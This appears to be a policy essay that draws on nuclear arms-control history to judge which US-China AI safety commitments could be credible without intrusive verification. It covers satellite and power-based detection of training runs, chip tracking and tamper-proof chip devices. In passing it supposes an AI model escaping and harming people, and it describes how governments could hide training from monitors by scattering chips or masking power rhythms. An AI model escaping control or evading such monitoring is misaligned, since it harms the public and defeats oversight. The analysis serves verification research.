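On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and short-range nuclear missile warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those for use in battle, from surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev responded eight days later with similar promises, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. Neither side needed its legislature's approval, which the Toda Peace Institute counts as an advantage of such steps.

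According to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, these promises were not legally binding and neither side could verify them. Outsiders could see very little, because a nuclear artillery shell fits in a small truck and the numbers were secret. Joshua Handler of Princeton University estimated that the American arsenal of tactical weapons fell from 7,165 in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001. He put the Soviet arsenal in 1991 at between 15,000 and 21,700, and the Russian one ten years later at 3,590. The uncertainty in the 1991 figure is almost twice the number of weapons Russia supposedly had left. The American figures were inconsistent too. The United States had promised to scrap all 850 warheads for one type of missile, but its records later showed that it had dismantled 1,170.

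Both sides cut their arsenals deeply because they had come to see many of these weapons as a burden. A study for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff found nuclear artillery troublesome, expensive and largely obsolete. After hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, Bush feared that Soviet warheads could fall into the wrong hands and wanted to give Gorbachev a reason to collect them. This fits the argument in Jane Vaynman's 2026 book that political upheaval can make arms control between enemies possible, as summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*.

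Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that Russia would have scrapped its weapons as obsolete anyway. If so, this is another case of the selection problem. But Bush made deeper cuts than his military advisers had proposed, and the prospect of a Soviet response was one of his reasons, so the exchange probably had some effect.

The secrecy repeatedly raised suspicions, and Russia has since rejected formal limits. In March 2026 an American admiral said Russia had up to 2,000 warheads for such weapons, while the Federation of American Scientists estimates 1,477, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The State Department sees no sign of a large increase, so most of the cuts have lasted.

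Both governments have nevertheless moved away from what they announced. Russia said in 2023 that it had stationed tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, three decades after withdrawing the Soviet ones from its neighbours. The US Congress has ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines, the kind of weapon Bush removed from them. Neither government had to withdraw from a treaty or give the other notice.

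### Four questions to ask

The theory and these cases suggest four questions about any promise that inspectors cannot check:

1. Does keeping the promise serve the state anyway?
2. Can outsiders see a breach?
3. Would they see it in time to respond?
4. How badly would a breach hurt the party that kept its word?

| Promise | Serves the state anyway? | Visible from outside? | In time? | Harm to the honest party |
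|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Yes | Yes, if the line is dead | Yes, with regular tests | Lost hours in a crisis |
| No tests in the atmosphere | Mostly, while underground tests are legal | Usually | Yes | Fallout, and a rival's lead in some weapon designs |
| Safe conduct at sea | Yes, except in legal disputes | Yes | Often only after a dangerous manoeuvre | A damaged ship and possibly deaths |
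| Withdrawal of tactical weapons | Yes in 1991, less so now | Hardly | Probably not | A disadvantage in a regional war |

A state's strong interest in keeping a promise can make up for outsiders' limited ability to check compliance, as it did with tactical nuclear weapons in the 1990s. But a new leader or a war can change that interest, and outsiders who cannot see a breach may not notice the change. The Biological Weapons Convention had this weakness when Soviet leaders decided they wanted the weapons after all.

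How much doubt a government can accept also depends on how much harm cheating could do. The United States could tolerate some doubt about the number of Russian artillery shells because its submarines carried enough nuclear weapons to destroy Russia regardless of that number. A government without a similar deterrent should demand a much better chance of timely detection, or promise less.

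## Which AI safety commitments could be credible without intrusive verification

A government could already believe some AI promises from a rival it distrusts, such as a promise to answer an emergency line, because a rival that broke them would mostly hurt itself. Promises to hold back the development of powerful AI are much less credible, because the rival could gain a great deal by cheating and outsiders would see only part of what it was doing.

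### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find sites drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. These sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment. The computers fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but need large cooling towers or chillers, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller sites.

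Construction is the earliest warning sign. A satellite-imagery specialist cited in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) says analysts can track the largest data centres through commercial satellite images and announcements of chip purchases. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) think a state would be more likely to hide a data centre underground or disguise it as a factory than to build it on the seabed. Large clusters need constant repairs, which are difficult to make underwater. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was interrupted about once every three hours.

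Chips are another source of evidence, because few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced chip-printing machines, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory those processors need. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think others could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Epoch has matched only 15 percent of the chips to particular buildings, though it looked only for large buildings. Scher and Thiergart would therefore focus on tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres.

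Anyone can also test a model that a company has released, but foreign testers can't test models that a laboratory or army keeps to itself, and those may be the most capable.

Finally, people who know about a violation may reveal it. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence among six ways to check an AI agreement, and consider these the easiest to start using because they need no new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The Soviet germ weapons programme was huge, yet no senior member defected until 1989.

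China can probably learn more about American AI from public sources than the United States can learn about Chinese AI. American companies file documents with regulators and local planning offices, and reporters read them.

### What they cannot see

Data centres are much harder to detect below 10 megawatts. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. A developer can also spread a training run over many small sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites occasionally combine their updates over an ordinary internet connection.

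Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates how hard it would be to find such a network in the United States. Sixteen H100s with their cooling use about 26 kilowatts, the same as 20 American homes. They would stand out on a separate electricity meter because they run day and night, so a cheat would put them inside a business that uses at least five times as much power as they do. About 235,000 American sites are large enough.

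A run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 of these small groups working for two years. Inspectors who visited just under 3,000 randomly chosen sites a year would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A run a tenth as large would need 13 groups, and for the same chance inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year, about as many as the American workplace safety agency makes.

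Utilities have found loads this small. BC Hydro, in British Columbia, compared the power entering its lines with the power its customers' meters recorded, and cut electricity theft by cannabis growers by more than 80 percent. But BC Hydro ran its own grid, and a government checking on a rival would have to rely on readings the rival supplied. Parshall's method therefore suits a government policing its own companies better than one policing another government.

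Improvements in algorithms leave no physical trace. Parshall estimates that efficiency has recently grown about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations two years from now would achieve what takes nine times as much computing today, without breaking a cap on operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that developers can improve a finished model by fine-tuning it, usually with less than 1 percent of the original computing, or by letting it work longer on each problem.

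Outsiders also cannot tell what a training run is for. A run that produces a better medical assistant looks the same in satellite images as one that produces a better hacking tool, and a single run may well produce both. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control has relied on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. AI has no comparable test that shows a system is dangerous before it does harm.

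### Eight commitments compared

The table applies the four questions drawn from earlier arms control to eight possible commitments. The last column covers the main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, which is that a government could stop wanting the rule and secretly break it for years.

| Commitment | Serves the state anyway? | Who would see a breach, and when? | Harm to the honest party | Does the BWC's weakness recur? |
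|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Yes | The other side, within minutes if the line is dead; perhaps never if a government hides an incident | Lost hours in a crisis | Hardly |
| Human control of nuclear use and major military action | Yes for nuclear use; less clearly for other operations | Insiders; outsiders perhaps only after a war | Possibly catastrophic | Yes |
| Publishing safety policies and test results | Partly | Anyone, at once, if publication stops; foreign testers, within weeks, if results for an open model are false | Small, unless others rely on the results | Yes, in a mild form |
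| Notice of very large training runs | Partly | Insiders; others months later, if the model comes out | Some lost time to prepare | Yes |
| Securing model weights against theft | Yes | The victim or the model's new users, often months later | Large if terrorists get the model | Hardly |
| Refusing to help non-state groups build weapons | Yes, for nearly all states | Testers, within days, for public models; nobody for secret help | Very large | A little |
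| Cap on training compute | Only if others keep it too | Satellites, before training starts, for big sites; probably nobody for scattered ones | Possibly a decisive disadvantage | Yes, and more severely |
| Ban on superintelligence | Only if leaders think they could not control it | Insiders, perhaps too late | Possibly unlimited | Yes, most severely of all |

### The incident channel

The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up is the most credible of these commitments, for the same reasons as the 1963 hotline. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes it as a channel for serious incidents involving each country's own models. The most likely breach is keeping quiet about an incident. The United States would have good reason to send a warning if one of its models broke into a Chinese server. But if a model escaped and harmed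 nobody abroad, a warning would only embarrass the country that sent it, and without one, its rival might never find out.

Governments should therefore expect to hear mainly about accidents they would probably have noticed anyway. These reports would still be useful because they would explain the damage. A government might falsely describe a deliberate cyberattack as an accident, but the recipient can still investigate as it would have without the channel.

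*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to communicate regularly. If they often reported minor incidents to each other, each could check the other's reports against its own records and get some idea of how far to trust the other's messages in an emergency.

### Human control of weapons

A system that could launch nuclear weapons without a human decision would break the 2024 pledge by Biden and Xi. No satellite could find such a system, because it would be software in the most secret part of a state's armed forces. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if a nuclear attack had killed the leadership, though by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to approve. The Western public learned about it only in 1993.

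The pledge to maintain human control over nuclear launches is credible without intrusive verification because leaders have strong reasons to keep it. The American president and the Chinese Communist Party both guard their authority over nuclear weapons, and neither has much reason to want a machine that could start a nuclear war without their approval. The pledge is less reassuring about the advice those leaders would receive. If an AI system wrongly told a president that missiles would land in ten minutes, and he ordered a launch, that would not break the pledge, because a human would have made the decision.

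Self-interest is a weaker reason to keep the November pledge on major military action. An army that waits for its officers to decide could lose to one that doesn't, especially in a fast exchange of missiles or cyberattacks. The race for AI supremacy could easily make either army regret the agreement, though Bessent said the race would not affect it, according to AsiaOne.

A breach would also be hard to define. An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour has 18 seconds for each, but he is still "involved" in every decision. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had often spent about 20 seconds checking a target in Gaza that an AI system called Lavender had marked. The public learned about Lavender only because insiders talked, months into the war, and the Israeli army disputed their account.

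The pledge on military action is therefore valuable if both armed forces already want officers in charge, but it would be nearly impossible to verify if one of them changed its mind. It may help officers under pressure to automate, because they can cite their own leader's promise. But neither government should plan its defences assuming that the other will keep the pledge.

Publishing military rules would make the pledge clearer. A Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If the United States and China each published the rules their forces follow for AI in major operations, they would learn whether they mean the same thing by human involvement, but not whether soldiers obeyed the rules.

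### Tests, theft and terrorism

Outsiders would notice if a laboratory stopped publishing its safety policy, but false test results are harder to catch. Foreign institutes can repeat tests on an open model, but with a private one they have to trust that the developer tested the model it uses and made a serious effort to find dangerous abilities. Scher and Thiergart expect secure computing to help confirm that the right model was tested. They warn that, even with this confirmed, the science of testing is still too young to establish many of the properties governments care about.

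A government could file respectable test results for years while hiding a dangerous project, much as the Soviet Union filed forms under the Biological Weapons Convention while running a secret weapons program. The misleading results would do little harm as long as other governments treated them only as information and did not relax their own precautions.

Governments have good selfish reasons to protect model weights, because a thief gets for free what a company spent heavily to develop. A breach would usually result from carelessness, and other countries might learn about it only when the stolen model appeared online. Companies may still spend too little on security, since strict rules slow their researchers and much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.

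Governments that promise each other to protect their model weights are probably also trying to steal from each other. American officials accuse Chinese hackers of taking company secrets, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers. A government can therefore credibly promise to protect its own models, but not to refrain from stealing a rival's. Protecting weights also achieves nothing when a company publishes them, as the leading Chinese companies mostly do.

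Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has barred every state from helping terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. An AI commitment could add that developers must make their models refuse to help with such weapons. If a public model gave an amateur useful instructions for making a dangerous virus, specialists in any country could discover this by testing it, often within days. They could report the flaw to the developer without publishing the instructions.

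This commitment would address a severe danger and serve nearly every government's interests. A state could secretly give a terrorist group an unrestricted model, probably without being detected, but it would risk an epidemic among its own people. Open models are a harder problem because a useful rule would have to cover what they can do after users have retrained them. China might then have to stop its companies from releasing some open models.

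Such a promise is less likely to work for cyberattacks. Bessent complained in November about "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using, but the US and Chinese governments both employ hackers.

### Notices and caps on training

The United States and Russia have warned each other about missile launches for decades, partly because each could see the other's launches anyway. Outsiders can see a data centre, but they can't see when a particular training run starts. On Parshall's assumptions, 100,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^27 operations in about five months, and a government that gave no notice might avoid suspicion throughout. If the company later released the model, others could make a rough guess at the size of the run.

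Notices of training runs would still have some value. Companies often boast about their biggest projects, so they would lose little by giving honest notice. A government that gave false notice would have to keep its story consistent with its chip purchases and with what employees told their friends. But the absence of a notice would not prove that no run is under way.

Whether outsiders could check a cap depends heavily on how high it is. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with strict limits, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. To reach the highest limit in two years, a developer would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, which should be detectable by satellite if the chips were all in one place. Reaching the lowest limit in the same time would take about 20 H100s, which outsiders would have no realistic chance of finding.

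Even the highest limit would be hard to enforce against a determined government, because the government could scatter the chips. To break the limit, it would need only 2 percent of the roughly one million chips that researchers might be unable to trace, if those chips are comparable to H100s.

Combining several kinds of evidence makes detection more likely. If satellites, chip records and informants each had an independent 30 percent chance of exposing a secret run in time, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 66 percent. By the formula for when cheating is worthwhile, this would deter a state that stood to gain up to about twice what it would lose if caught. Deterring a state that stood to gain ten times what it would lose would require a 91 percent chance of detection. The three chances are also unlikely to be independent, since a government that hides its buildings carefully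 will probably watch its staff carefully too.

A high cap is also easier to trust than a low one because, if both countries may legally run very powerful models, secretly running one slightly above the limit gives a smaller advantage. But a higher cap would also do less to slow AI down.

### A ban on superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence would be hard to monitor because governments have no agreed way to measure it, and a forbidden project might look like an ordinary training run until its last weeks. Much of the work could consist of improving algorithms. Insiders would have the best chance of recognising such a project, but a government that had just gained a decisive advantage might no longer fear how others would react when they found out.

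Whether leaders would keep a ban on superintelligent systems depends mostly on whether they believe they could control one. A leader who expects to lose control has nothing to gain by building one, so he would comply even without monitoring. A leader who expects to stay in control could gain more than from any earlier weapon, and no plausible penalty would deter him. Convincing evidence that such systems escape control could therefore do more to sustain a ban than better satellite monitoring.

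But beliefs can change quickly. A new leader might be more optimistic, or a laboratory might tell its government that it had solved the control problem. The other side would not see the change, just as Western governments did not see the Soviet leadership's growing interest in germ weapons around 1970. A ban that relied only on shared fear would be worth having while the fear lasted, but no government could safely stake its survival on a ban without inspectors or something close to them.

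### Devices that confirm one fact

Some devices could confirm a narrow fact about a chip or data centre without revealing anything else, much as American inspectors used a sensor to check whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was banned. Several designs exist, and they differ in how much access they need.

The least intrusive method checks a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a random question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back after 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The weak point is the secret key, because anyone who extracts it can make another machine answer in the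 chip's place. The method also doesn't show what the chip is doing.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests developing such checks for export controls first and using them in AI agreements later. That would give engineers practice but could also damage the technology's reputation. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shut-off functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. A location check that the United States designed to enforce its own sanctions would be unlikely to create mutual trust.

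A power meter could help show whether a data centre is training AI. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Chips that answer customers' questions have no such rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows the rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The software recognised at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, and gave a false alarm 1 percent of the time.

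Only one of the eight tested ways of hiding the rhythm worked well. Varying the amount of work in each step let an operator escape notice in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the software still caught at least 87 percent of these runs. In small experiments, training an equally good model this way also took roughly two to four times as much computing.

These results are impressive for a simple meter, but Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data, and other work with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from a real Nvidia H200, but only from one chip. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates an upper limit on how much hidden computing could take place at a given power reading. All these methods need someone to install sensors inside the rival's data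 centre and check later that nobody has tampered with them.

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A small trusted processor sits in a sealed case with the AI chip and monitors the chip's instructions and data. It could count the chip's operations and sign a statement that the chip took part in no training run above an agreed size, without revealing the model. If somebody opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could disable the chip.

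Rivals would first have to agree on who builds the device. In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that each side could supply its own processor and that the device could lock itself if the processors' outputs differed. Neither side would then have to trust the other's processor, but both would still have to trust the case, so Aarne and Petrie propose putting one side's case inside the other's.

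They would also have to guard against sabotage at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart a random sample, for example one device in a thousand. If 1,000 devices were compromised, this would catch at least one 63 percent of the time. If 100 were, it would catch one only about 10 percent of the time, and a thief might need only one compromised device to copy a model. The millions of AI chips already in use have no such device, so governments would have to register or retire them.

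Time may be the biggest obstacle. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still listed it among ideas without a working prototype. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls, and that the new chips would then take another four years to spread. A programme that started now would finish between 2032 and 2034, after several more generations of AI models and too late for an agreement that governments wanted this year.

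Ansari rates 20 such mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least ready. Some also raise political objections that better engineering will not remove. A device that can confirm compliance can often also switch a chip off, and few governments would let a foreign government control that switch. An agreement could limit the device to reporting, which would make the agreement more acceptable but slower to stop a violator.

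### Russia, Iran and North Korea

These three states lack the chips to break a promise about frontier training, so such a promise would be easy to believe but would achieve little. Their promises about weapons matter much more.

Russia, like the United States, has an interest in keeping nuclear launches under human control. But a Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, and outsiders don't know how much of it is automatic. On the battlefield, Russia has a growing reason to rely on machines, since jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. It might sign a pledge that covers only the start of major operations, because that would not restrict its drones. An incident channel would be more useful than such a pledge, particularly because Russia and NATO already suspect each other of cyberattacks.

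Iran would probably reject even modest access to its data centres, for fear of helping its enemies choose targets. Iran's promise not to help non-state groups build weapons raises more doubt than most, because it arms Hezbollah and the Houthis. The United States has armed such groups too, including Afghan guerrillas in the 1980s. But Iran suffered Iraqi chemical attacks in that decade, so it has its own reasons to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, though not to give up cyberattacks.

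North Korea is the hardest case. Its hackers steal for the state, so it would gain by breaking a promise not to steal AI models. It also has no advanced models of its own for such a promise to protect. Human control of nuclear weapons is also less certain there. A 2022 law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. This may refer to orders that officers already hold rather than to software, but the wording still fits poorly with a pledge that a human will decide.

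Other governments have good evidence about North Korea's nuclear tests. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) notes that an international network of more than 300 monitoring stations identified all six. The stations could do this without North Korea's permission because the explosions shook the ground far beyond its borders. But seismographs could not detect whether North Korea had put AI in charge of launching its missiles.
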